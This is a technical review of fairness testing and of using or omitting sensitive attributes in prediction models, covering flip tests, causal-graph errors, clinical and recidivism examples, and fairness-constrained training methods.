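*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) starts with a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience. An ordinary flip test can't change gender in this model's inputs, because gender isn't one of them. FlipTest instead uses optimal transport to pair each woman with a man, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible while making the women's partners match the male population. It then lists the women who receive a different decision from their partners.

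The model rejects some of these women but hires their partners, and the reverse happens to others. If the two groups are the same size, the model hires women and men at the same rate. In the hiring example, the women who did worse than their partners had much less work experience, and the women who did better had much longer hair than those who did worse. Black and colleagues leave it to someone who knows the job to decide whether using experience is justified.

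On the red car data, this pairing would give the right answer. With a single feature, optimal transport pairs people with the same rank within their groups, and a driver whose race changes in that causal model also keeps the same rank. Each driver's taste for red cars differs from their partner's by one point, so the unaware model's prediction changes by 0.8, as in the causal calculation. Black and colleagues also report that their law school results led to conclusions similar to those from Kusner and colleagues' causal model.

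The pairing is wrong if changing race would affect drivers differently, as in Silva's version with two levels of aggressiveness. It is also wrong if $A$ did not cause some of the differences between the groups. Black and colleagues do not claim to show causation. With several features, who is paired with whom also depends on how the tester measures distance.

*TabChange* describes a tool that edits each record instead of pairing it with another one. The tool first measures the mutual information between $A$ and every other column. If no value exceeds 0.1, it switches only $A$. Otherwise, it trains one network to compress records into a code and a second to predict $A$ from that code. The first network is also trained to make the second one's predictions fail. A decoder then rebuilds the record from the code and the new value of $A$, which changes the related columns too.

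The evaluation covers six real datasets and one synthetic one. An edited record counts as valid if it satisfies rules mined from the data and no rival method produces a valid record closer to the original. TabChange had the highest share of valid records in 8 of 11 cases that involved one attribute. For sex in the Adult data, 63.9% of its records were valid, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

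Five of those eight wins were plain flips, which are hard to beat on closeness because they change only one column. An unaware model would pass all five whatever proxies it uses. One of the five was race in COMPAS, where Arévalo and Oliva found large gaps between groups even after averaging. The German Credit results also suggest that checking columns one at a time for a link to age may miss some dependencies. No column's mutual information with age exceeded 0.04, yet only 43% of records satisfied the mined rules after a plain flip of age.

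The result can depend on the threshold. In the red car example, the mutual information between race and taste for red cars is about 0.11, which is above the threshold, so TabChange would adjust the taste too. If race shifted that taste by 0.9 points instead of 1, the mutual information would be about 0.09, which is below it, and the tool would change only race. The unaware model would then appear unaffected, although the true change in its prediction would be about 0.75.

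*TabChange* does not test any classifier, aware or unaware. A tester could feed the edited records to an unaware model, but its predictions could change only for records in which the tool had altered columns other than the sensitive attribute.

### Using causal links to guide a search

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) describes CausalFT, a tool that uses a causal graph to find more failures of the ordinary flip test. It works with existing programs that generate test records. CausalFT infers the graph from the training data, assuming linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and picks the feature that $A$ affects directly and most strongly. For race in the paper's law school data, this is the LSAT score.

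CausalFT starts from pairs of records that may differ in both $A$ and the chosen feature. It holds those two columns fixed while the existing program varies the others. But a final pair counts as discriminatory only if its records differ in $A$ alone. If they also differ in the chosen feature, CausalFT searches the test data for a replacement record so that the pair differs only in $A$. About 24% of the pairs needed this repair, and it worked for about 81% of them.

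Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six generators and tested four types of model on eight datasets. CausalFT improved on the original generator in 93% of the 1,296 comparisons, which covered all the attributes and three measures of success. In one case, for gender in the Dutch dataset, it found 3,440 discriminatory records among 10,000, while the generator alone found 3,020. In 64% of the comparisons, CausalFT also beat a version that chose the extra feature by correlation.

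An unaware model would have no discriminatory records under this procedure, because the two records in each final pair differ only in $A$. The models that Du and Chen tested must therefore have received $A$ as an input. The other two measures compare groups within the generated records, so an unaware model could still show a gap on those.

The table compares the tests and gives the change that each would find in the unaware red car model.

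| Test | What changes besides $A$ | What the tester relies on | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flip test | Nothing | No causal knowledge | 0 |
| Simulation from a causal graph | Everything downstream of $A$ in the graph | The right graph and equations | 0.8 |
| FlipTest | All features, to match the other group | A distance measure | 0.8 |
| TabChange | Related columns, if one exceeds the threshold | Associations between pairs of columns | 0.8 if its networks learn the shift |
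| CausalFT | Nothing in the final pairs | A graph, only to guide the search | 0 |

### How a wrong graph produces a false pass

In the graph that CausalFT inferred from the Adult data, age affects marital status, which in turn affects gender. The second arrow can't be right. The error does little harm in CausalFT, where the graph only guides the search. But a tester who used this graph to decide what else to change along with gender would keep marital status the same, and an unaware model could then use marital status as a proxy for gender and still pass the test. Du and Chen report that graphs inferred from resampled data differed by only 1.6 edges on average and call them reliable, but the program could be making the same mistake on every sample.

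Ma and colleagues work through two such errors in a model of salaries. Race affects education ($X_1$), education affects salary ($Y$), and salary affects the type of car a person buys ($X_2$):

$$X_1 = A + U + \text{noise}, \quad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \quad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

If each noise term has variance 1, a regression that predicts salary from education and car gives $\hat{Y} = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Adding race wouldn't change it, because race affects salary only through education. When race changes from 0 to 1, education and car both rise by 1, so the prediction also rises by 1.

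Suppose the tester reverses the arrow between salary and car. Race no longer affects the car in this graph, so only education changes and the test measures a change of 0.5. A regression that predicted salary from the car alone would pass with no measured change, although its true change is about 0.76 if $U$ also has variance 1.

If the tester draws the other arrows correctly but omits the one from race to education, race affects none of the features in the tester's graph, so changing race doesn't change the prediction. The test is then an ordinary flip test, which every unaware model passes. Ma and colleagues suggest that an analyst could easily miss this arrow when one group is small, as in their example, where the minority makes up 10% of the data.

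They also simulated data with four groups, two of which made up only 5% each. They built models that were meant to be counterfactually fair, using either the true graph or a wrong one, and measured how far the predictions really moved when group membership changed. With one method, reversing the arrows around the car variable raised the average distance from 3.07 to 3.79. Omitting the arrow from $A$ raised the distance between the largest group and one of the smallest from 2.55 to 3.62. (Even the models built on the true graph were well above zero, perhaps because of errors in estimating the hidden factors.)

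The reversed arrows also lowered the prediction error, from 1.34 to 1.30, because they let the model use the car. So checking accuracy would not have exposed the mistake.

The law school experiment has the same weakness for its fair models. Fair K would pass a test based on the causal graph that Kusner and colleagues used to build it, even if that graph is wrong. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that the definition of counterfactual fairness refers to the true causal model, which an analyst's fitted model only approximates.

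A causal graph may also omit a hidden common cause of several variables. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) gives a procedure for finding the largest possible difference between two counterfactually fair predictors when such a cause has biased one of them. The procedure applies to causal models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term.

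Ma and colleagues' remedy, CLAIRE, learns counterfactual records from the data. Like TabChange, it compresses each record into a code with as little information about $A$ as possible and rebuilds the record with another value of $A$. It then trains a predictor to treat the original and rebuilt records alike. On Adult, CLAIRE was about 78% accurate and scored as well on fairness as the models built from the assumed graph. But Robertson and colleagues tested a trained version of CLAIRE on Adult and found little improvement over exponentiated gradient reduction.

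Ma and colleagues concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without a causal model, and CLAIRE does rely on a causal assumption, that no other variable influences $A$. It therefore treats every association with $A$ as an effect of $A$. If some associations have another source, such as a mother's race, CLAIRE will remove more information than the definition requires. A model based on a causal graph with missing arrows can instead keep information that the definition requires it to remove.

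## When does leaving the attribute out help, and when does it do harm?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute tends to help when the recorded outcomes are biased against one group, because a model that receives the attribute can reproduce the whole bias. It tends to do harm when the outcomes are unbiased but the same feature value predicts different outcomes in different groups. A dataset can have both problems, so an analyst may have to weigh one against the other.

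### One rule for two groups

An unaware model's prediction $\mu(x)$ is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, $\mu(x,0)$ and $\mu(x,1)$. If those rates differ, the prediction is wrong for at least one group. Each group's error equals the difference between the rates times the other group's share of the people with features $x$, so the group with fewer of those people has the larger error.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, retell an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the general population does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership may then pick the wrong members of the minority.

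Suppose 900 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 500 jobs, and half of each group studied finance and half engineering. In the majority, 60% of finance graduates and 40% of engineers would succeed in the job. In the minority, the rates are reversed. Across all applicants, finance graduates succeed 58% of the time and engineers 42%, so the unaware employer hires every finance graduate. The aware employer hires finance graduates from the majority and engineers from the minority.

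| | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Successful majority hires | 270 of 450 | 270 of 450 |
| Successful minority hires | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall success rate | 58% | 60% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |

Using the sensitive attribute doesn't make the majority worse off here. Both employers hire half of each group, so both satisfy demographic parity, and the employer with the worse rule does better on the flip test.

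A strong proxy would have solved the unaware employer's problem. If the applications also listed a language that only the minority speaks, a flexible model could learn to treat degrees differently for its speakers, and the employer would hire the same people as the aware one. Proxies therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit of leaving the attribute out.

In *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, Haeri and Zweig (2020) give a similar example in which a single straight-line rule classifies 97% of the majority and 71% of the minority correctly, while separate rules classify everyone correctly. They suggest checking for this before training by testing whether each feature has the same distribution in both groups, first among people with good outcomes and then among people with bad ones. Separate rules need enough data, though, because with only a few dozen minority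 records, noise in the group's own estimates could cause more error than bias in the pooled estimates.

### College admission and recidivism

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change only how people use predictions, not how they estimate them. A college that wants more Black students can set a different admission threshold for each group, but it should still include race in its predictions if that improves them. In their empirical example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

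The reason is clearest when each group has a fixed number of places. The college gets the strongest class by ranking each group's applicants on $\mu(x,a)$ and admitting from the top of each list. Ranking them on $\mu(x)$ can at best match that result, and in the hiring example it ranks minority applicants in reverse order. However, if race only shifted predictions by a constant and the other features carried no information about race, both methods would put each group's applicants in the same order, and the college would need race only to set the thresholds. The argument also assumes that the predicted outcome is what the college cares about.

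The clearest evidence on recidivism concerns sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examined COMPAS scores, which do not take sex into account, for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point gap held across the scale.

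This difference can change whom a court should detain. Corbett-Davies and Goel think a court should detain people whose risk exceeds $c/b$, where $c$ is the harm of detaining someone and $b$ is the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, the cut-off is 50%. The court should then detain men who score seven and release women who score seven, so treating them alike would be wrong for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that by taking sex into account, a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety. Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions already use sex-specific tools.

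This is good evidence that the score overstates women's risk, provided the records capture men's and women's reoffending equally well. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, some of the gap comes from policing.

### Clinical models with and without race

Doctors have argued for years about whether risk calculators should ask for a patient's race. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that if race adds predictive power, leaving it out lowers patients' welfare whenever knowing a patient's race would change the best decision. Some critics want a plausible causal mechanism before a calculator adjusts for race, but Manski replies that prediction doesn't require one.

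The welfare at stake depends on how many decisions change. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used US survey data on about 18,000 adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Among Asian patients with a 1% risk according to the unaware model, about 2% had diabetes. Among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had it. Since guidelines suggest screening above a risk of roughly 1.5%, the unaware model would wrongly turn away some Asian patients and screen some White patients needlessly. Adding family history, income, insurance status and other features did not fix this, so the proxies in the data were too weak to replace race.

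But the benefit of adding race was small. Coots and colleagues valued detecting a case at 70 times the cost of screening. If screening costs \$100, an Asian patient with a 2% risk gains $0.02 \times 7{,}000 - 100 = 40$ dollars on average from being screened. Both models gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of every other group. Adding race was worth about \$1.50 per person on average, and about \$8 per Asian person.

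The same team extended the analysis to three more diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). They took race-aware models that doctors already use and averaged the predictions over race, with weights that depend on the patient's other features. This approximates dropping the race column. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 people, where 1 is the benefit of intervening for one person who has or would develop the disease.

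| Disease | Same decision from both models | Net benefit, unaware | Added by awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains from including the attribute are small because the people whose decisions change are close to the cut-off, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment nearly cancel out. The gains can be larger when treatment is rationed. If only the quarter of patients at highest cardiovascular risk could get statins, including the attribute would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients, on top of 533 from the unaware model. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

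These figures treat the race-aware predictions as correct, so the comparison could not favor the unaware model. In practice, an adjustment for race can be wrong. Laboratories used to estimate kidney function with an equation that raised the result for Black patients. According to *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, this adjustment was wrong and could delay referrals to specialists and transplants. A national task force's work led to an equation without race, and some doctors now measure cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle mass than the older marker's does. Replacing race with a better measurement of what it was supposed to stand for avoids the choice between an aware and an unaware model.

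In 2026, US heart guidelines made a similar change when they adopted PREVENT, a risk calculator that does not use race, in place of an older one that did. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also adds predictors such as kidney health and draws on data from 6 million patients, while the old calculator relied on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to removing race alone. PREVENT also uses zip code to estimate social deprivation, which correlates with race, so it still uses information related to race even though race is not an input. That seems reasonable if deprivation is what raises the risk.

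Comparisons that measure real outcomes give mixed results. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) compared models at a 5% risk threshold. Adding race increased the net benefit for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but the race-neutral model did better for Black and non-Hispanic White patients.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, which helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary tract infection. The first version used race. The third version dropped it and added two predictors, previous infections and how long the fever had lasted. The third version came significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and other children. It changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112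 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly from yes to no.

Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the resulting care, taking into account the downsides of tests, treatment and missed infections. On a scale where higher is better, the average was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. They conclude that the revision improved the fairness of the predictions but not of the outcomes. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The gap in expected value between the racial groups shrank by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027, yet they report a p-value of 0.437. A change three times its standard deviation would normally be significant, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The new version also added two predictors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping race.

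### Which inputs people accept

The arguments so far concern a model's results. Under process fairness, a decision is fair if it uses only information that people consider fair to use. Wu and colleagues see an advantage in judging a model by its inputs, because that judgement doesn't depend on possibly biased data or a faulty model.

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses for bail decisions, such as the defendant's criminal history, friends' arrests and school grades. Most respondents considered five of the ten unfair to use. The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain the answers, including whether the information is relevant, reliable, private, or the result of a person's own choices. They could use a person's ratings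 of a feature on these properties to predict that person's judgement of whether it was fair to use, with more than 85% accuracy. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their explanations. The two properties concerned with discrimination did not significantly improve the predictions.

None of the ten features was race or sex, so process fairness requires much more than deleting a sensitive column. It also gives a reason to object to some proxies directly. Someone may think it unfair to use a parent's arrest because the defendant didn't choose it, whether or not it correlates with race. But process fairness can't settle every case, because respondents often disagreed, mainly about facts such as whether a feature causes crime.

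A more recent survey did ask about demographic features. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) asked US graduates what a model that predicts reoffending should take into account. Of those surveyed, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and only 6.0% race. Most would therefore reject the sex-specific tools that Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend.

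People who favour blind algorithms might change their minds if they knew the consequences. In Nyarko, Goel and Sommers's *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021), many respondents said they preferred blind algorithms, but they no longer saw blindness as a moral imperative when it put marginalised groups at a disadvantage. The effect was similar among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. Concern for appearances may also lead people to prefer blindness. The Amsterdam School of Economics' *bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes experiments by Hagai Rabinovitch, Linh Vu and Shaul Shalvi, in which people often chose not to learn job candidates' gender or race, despite knowing that this choice would make their hiring more biased and less accurate.

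These findings weaken the claim that most people want blindness for its own sake. They don't show that people who do want it are wrong, or that trust is unimportant. If patients avoid a doctor who asks about race, the harm from lost care could easily outweigh the \$1.50 per person. Manski acknowledges that many patients take offence, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let this stop efforts to make risk assessment more accurate.

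### Respect, privacy and misuse

Many people object to using a sensitive attribute because it means judging individuals by their group. A man with a COMPAS score of seven might reasonably complain that a sex-specific tool counts other men's crimes against him. Dropping sex answers the complaint only in part, since any statistical model bases its predictions on the records of similar people. If the remaining features reveal sex, the model still infers it implicitly and adjusts its prediction accordingly. If the proxies are weak, the unaware model treats men and women with the same record alike, and someone who values that for its own sake can accept the loss of accuracy.

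Leaving the attribute out can also protect privacy, since a company that never collects applicants' religion cannot leak it or hand it over. But a model can still treat applicants according to what their other data imply about their religion, and the company will find this harder to notice without a record of the attribute.

Banning an attribute also makes crude misuse harder. A lender can't subtract points from every Black applicant's score if the software never receives race, and an outsider can check this with a flip test. But determined discriminators have other methods, such as the literacy tests that Corbett-Davies and Goel mention, which US officials used to disenfranchise Black voters without referring to race. They also describe a bank that discriminates by leaving other information out of its model. It predicts default from neighbourhood alone and deliberately ignores income and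 credit history. Its scores can be accurate on average for each group within every neighbourhood, yet the bank denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users similar to those on a list an advertiser uploaded. Facebook later introduced a version that did not use certain demographic features. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* reports experiments that gave both versions lists skewed by gender, age, race or political views. Both produced skewed audiences, so an advertiser who wanted to exclude a group could still do so by choosing the right list.

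Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) find in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that the best rules for preventing misuse depend on how much builders disclose to the regulator. This seems right, because a regulator that can inspect the training data, the predicted outcome and the final model can look for discrimination directly. A ban on the attribute is one of the few rules a regulator can enforce if it can only send test records to the model.

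### Labels that already record discrimination

The best statistical argument for leaving the attribute out is that the outcome itself may be biased. In the earlier example of supervisors who gave men an extra point, the model that used sex reproduced the whole bonus, and dropping sex removed 80% of it. Dropping sex would have removed less of the bonus if the proxies had been stronger.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) studied a real outcome that may have this problem. They trained neural networks to predict whether staff at a Boston emergency department admitted a patient, using records with 376,211 usable visits. Staff admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients.

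Adding race to the model left its accuracy unchanged at 76.8%. It raised White patients' predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points on average, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The share of actual admissions that the model correctly predicted fell from 61.3% to 59.2%.

If staff sent Black and Hispanic patients home when they would have admitted equally ill White patients, the aware model learned to repeat that bias, and leaving race out was an improvement. If those patients were less ill in ways that the data didn't capture, the aware model was right. Records of past decisions aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Data on what happened to patients after they went home would be more informative.

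Another drawback of dropping the attribute is that it removes corrections along with biases. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring data, sex helped the model interpret women's shorter experience, and leaving it out reduced both the share of women selected and the model's accuracy, which fell from 77% to 74%. An analyst who has the attribute should therefore fit the model with and without it and see which way the predictions move before choosing.

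### Conditions that favour each choice

When the labels are sound, the effect of dropping an attribute depends on whether a high prediction brings help or punishment. The unaware model pulls both groups towards a common average, which has four possible results:

| | High prediction brings help | High prediction brings punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Group's risk is higher than predicted | Members miss help they need, like Asian patients in diabetes screening | Members escape some punishment, like men with a COMPAS score of seven |
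| Group's risk is lower than predicted | Members get help they don't need, like White patients in diabetes screening | Members receive undue punishment, like women with a COMPAS score of seven |

The case for including a sensitive attribute is strongest when the labels are reliable, another feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups, and the prediction is used to allocate scarce help. Using race to find the patients who most need a limited supply of statins doesn't lower anyone's standing and can prevent many missed cases. If help is plentiful and the cut-off for giving it is set where its benefits equal its drawbacks, using race improves decisions so little that a modest loss of trust could justify leaving it out.

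Punishment calls for more caution, since awareness can lower one group's predicted risk only by raising another's. There is a reasonable case for including sex when courts predict violent crime, because it prevents the detention of low-risk women and because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, researchers consider arrests for violence less prone to recording bias. The case for including race is much weaker in a model trained on arrests for minor drug offences, because police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct. A model that used race would present that difference as a difference in risk. Leaving race out reduces the error, but previous arrests reintroduce some of it. Predicting an outcome that depends less on policing would do more good than either including or omitting race.

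## How does unawareness compare with fairness-constrained training?

Fairness-constrained training usually leaves a smaller gap between groups than unawareness does, but it often lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. It requires the sensitive attribute in the training data, though the finished model doesn't have to take the attribute as an input. A model that doesn't take it as an input passes a flip test just as an unaware model does, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two.

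### Minimising error under a limit on the gap

Suppose that a lender wants similar approval rates for men and women. Constrained training looks for the classifier $h$ that makes the fewest mistakes while keeping each group's approval rate within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate:

$$\min_h P(h(X)\neq Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|P(h(X)=1\mid A=a)-P(h(X)=1)\big|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } a$$

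This is an approximate version of demographic parity. For equalized odds, the lender would apply the same kind of limit separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out that two groups' rates can differ by up to twice the chosen bound, since one group may be above the overall rate and the other below it. The largest possible gap is smaller when the two groups differ in size. If women make up a quarter of applicants, a bound of 3 percentage points allows a gap of 4 points between men and women.

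Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve this problem with a method they call exponentiated gradient reduction. It produces a randomised classifier $Q$, which picks one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each decision. Randomising makes the limit easier to meet. If one classifier approves men 10 percentage points more often than women and another does the reverse, choosing between them with equal probability gives men and women the same overall approval rate.

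The method replaces the hard limit with penalties, which gives the Lagrangian

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big[\gamma_k(Q)-\varepsilon\big]$$

$\text{err}(Q)$ is the error rate on the training data. Each group has two constraints, one against too high an approval rate and one against too low a rate. For constraint $k$, $\gamma_k(Q)$ is how far the group's rate lies from the overall rate in the direction that constraint limits, and $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit by which $\gamma_k(Q)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

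Training then resembles a game in which one player chooses classifiers to make $L$ small and the other chooses penalties to make it large:

1. Give every constraint a score $\theta_k$ of zero.
2. Convert the scores into penalties, $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j})$, where $B$ caps their total.
3. Use the penalties to work out what it costs to approve or reject each person in the training data, and train an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
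4. Pool this classifier with the earlier ones, so that each has an equal chance of making any given decision, and average the penalties so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small tolerance $\nu$ by changing their choice.
5. Otherwise, add $\eta\,[\gamma_k(h)-\varepsilon]$ to each score, where $h$ is the latest classifier and $\eta$ is a step size, and return to step 2.

In the first round, the penalties for rates that are too high and too low cancel out, so the first classifier is the most accurate one. If it approves too few women, the score for the constraint it violates rises, and the exponential in step 2 quickly shifts the penalties towards that constraint.

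Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier has close to the lowest error possible under the constraint. Their guarantee is looser for small groups, because a few dozen records give only a rough estimate of a group's approval rate. The method can also be slow, because each round trains a new classifier and halving the tolerance $\nu$ can quadruple the number of rounds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists this repeated training and the method's sensitivity to settings such as the step size as drawbacks. The original method handles only yes-or-no outcomes, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two classes.

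### How the penalties change the cut-off

An example with invented numbers shows what step 3 does to individual applicants. Women again make up a quarter of applicants, and the first classifier approves too few of them. An ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss. If the penalties add 0.1 to the loss for approving any man, they must subtract 0.3 for approving any woman, because the adjustments must average zero over all applicants.

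The classifier in step 3 sees these adjustments only as weights on the training records. A woman who repaid counts 1.3 times and a woman who defaulted 0.7 times, while the weights for men are 0.9 and 1.1. The classifier doesn't need sex as an input to use the weights. If it lacks that input, the expected cost of approving someone with features $x$ is $1-\mu(x)+0.1-0.4\,P(\text{woman}\mid x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the chance of repayment, and the expected cost of rejecting them is $\mu(x)$. The cheapest rule is therefore to approve when

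$$\mu(x) > 0.55-0.2\,P(\text{woman}\mid x)$$

Without the constraint, the cut-off would be 0.5 for everyone. With it, the cut-off ranges from 0.55 for people whose features only a man could have to 0.35 for people whose features only a woman could have. It stays at 0.5 for people whose features suggest a 25% chance of being a woman, which is the share of women among all applicants. A sufficiently flexible classifier will therefore learn to estimate sex from the other features and use the estimate in its decisions.

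If the classifier takes sex as an input, it does not have to infer sex from other information. The rule then uses group-specific thresholds of 0.55 for men and 0.35 for women.

### Reweighing and adversarial training

Reweighing uses fixed weights that the analyst calculates once, before training. Each record with attribute $a$ and outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

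If half of all applicants are women, half of all applicants repaid, and 20% are women who repaid, reweighing gives each of those women a weight of $0.25/0.20=1.25$. In the weighted data, men and women repay equally often. But other features may still differ between men and women with the same outcome, so a model trained on the weighted data can still have a gap between its predictions for men and women. Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighing often left substantial gaps.

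Adversarial training, which TabChange also uses, adds a second model that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute, here from the first model's prediction or internal calculations. Training penalises the first model whenever the second predicts the attribute well. The second model is not needed after training.

### Four designs and the flip test

These methods differ in when they use the attribute.

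| Design | $A$ used in training | $A$ an input at prediction | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware model | No | No | Zero |
| Constrained, reweighed or averaged model without $A$ as an input | Yes | No | Zero |
| Unaware score with group-specific thresholds | No | Yes | Share of people scoring between the thresholds |
| Aware model, with or without a constraint | Yes | Yes | Usually above zero |

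The zeros assume that the model is deterministic, in which case the earlier proof covers both of the first two rows.

In the third row, the lender uses $A$ only after training, to choose the thresholds and apply them to each applicant. Suppose the thresholds are 0.55 for men and 0.35 for women. Relabelling a woman who scores between 0.35 and 0.55 as a man turns her approval into a rejection, so the flip test counts the lender's deliberate correction as discrimination. If the lender went back to a single cut-off, the flip rate would fall to zero, but the gap in approval rates would return.

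A randomised classifier can fail a flip test without using $A$. If it approves people with a certain record 30% of the time, two independent runs on that record will disagree with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$, whether or not the tester changes the sex field in between. A tester who can't fix the random seed can run each unaltered record twice and check whether flipping the attribute increases the disagreement. The lender could also use a single classifier. Agarwal and colleagues find one by training a classifier for each of a range of penalties and picking the best compromise between error and gap, which is practical only when there are few constraints.

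### Baselines with and without the attribute

Measuring what a fairness constraint adds to unawareness requires a baseline trained without the sensitive attribute $A$ as an input. Papers call their baselines "unconstrained", "vanilla", "naïve" or "ERM" (empirical risk minimisation, meaning ordinary training), but readers cannot tell from these names whether $A$ was an input.

Agarwal and colleagues' "unconstrained" baseline is an aware model. One of the competing methods needed $A$ at prediction, so they gave it to every method to make the comparison fair. On Adult, COMPAS and law school data, nearly all the methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, while on Dutch census data the loss was relatively larger. These results therefore apply to the last row of the table. By contrast, AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, drops the protected attribute from the inputs by default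 when it runs the same algorithm. A user who keeps the default gets a model from the second row, which may not match the published results.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, used a truly unaware baseline. They trained the same kind of small neural network in three ways: without the sensitive attribute, without the attribute and several related features, and with a penalty on the correlation between the attribute and the prediction. The gaps are differences in the average predicted probability, in percentage points. The last column covers only people whose recorded outcome was positive.

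| Data and attribute | Model | Accuracy | Gap, everyone | Gap, positive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Unaware | 85.6% | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| | Related features also deleted | 80.1% | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| | Penalty | 84.5% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| COMPAS, race | Unaware | 68.1% | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| | Related features also deleted | 59.5% | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| | Penalty | 67.4% | 12.2 | 15.4 |

The penalty did better than deleting the related features on every measure in both datasets. Compared with plain unawareness, it reduced the overall gap by about a third on Adult and somewhat less on COMPAS, while lowering accuracy by about one point. Deleting the related features lowered accuracy far more and slightly widened the overall gap on COMPAS.

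### Constraints when nobody has the attribute

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, tried to get the benefit of a constraint without data on $A$. Generalized linear models are a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Their method first sorts people into probable groups, using a few features that the analyst believes are related to $A$. It then subtracts from each feature the part that the estimated groups predict, and fits a logistic regression by minimising

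$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\times\text{association between predictions and estimated groups}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, they report an accuracy of 83.7% and a gap of 5.8 points on Adult, and 67.8% and 13.2 points on COMPAS. This would put the method close to the model that Zhao and colleagues penalised using the true attribute. (Lin and Booth's figures for the unaware and penalised models are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues.)

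The evidence for this is weak. Lin and Booth measure their method's gap between estimated groups, and the estimates are poor, with an AUC for identifying the true group of 0.70 on Adult and 0.62 on COMPAS. Making predictions similar across badly estimated groups could leave a much larger gap between actual men and women. They also describe the gap on Adult as falling to near zero, an improvement of about 50%, but it falls from 8.9 to 5.8, which is 35%.

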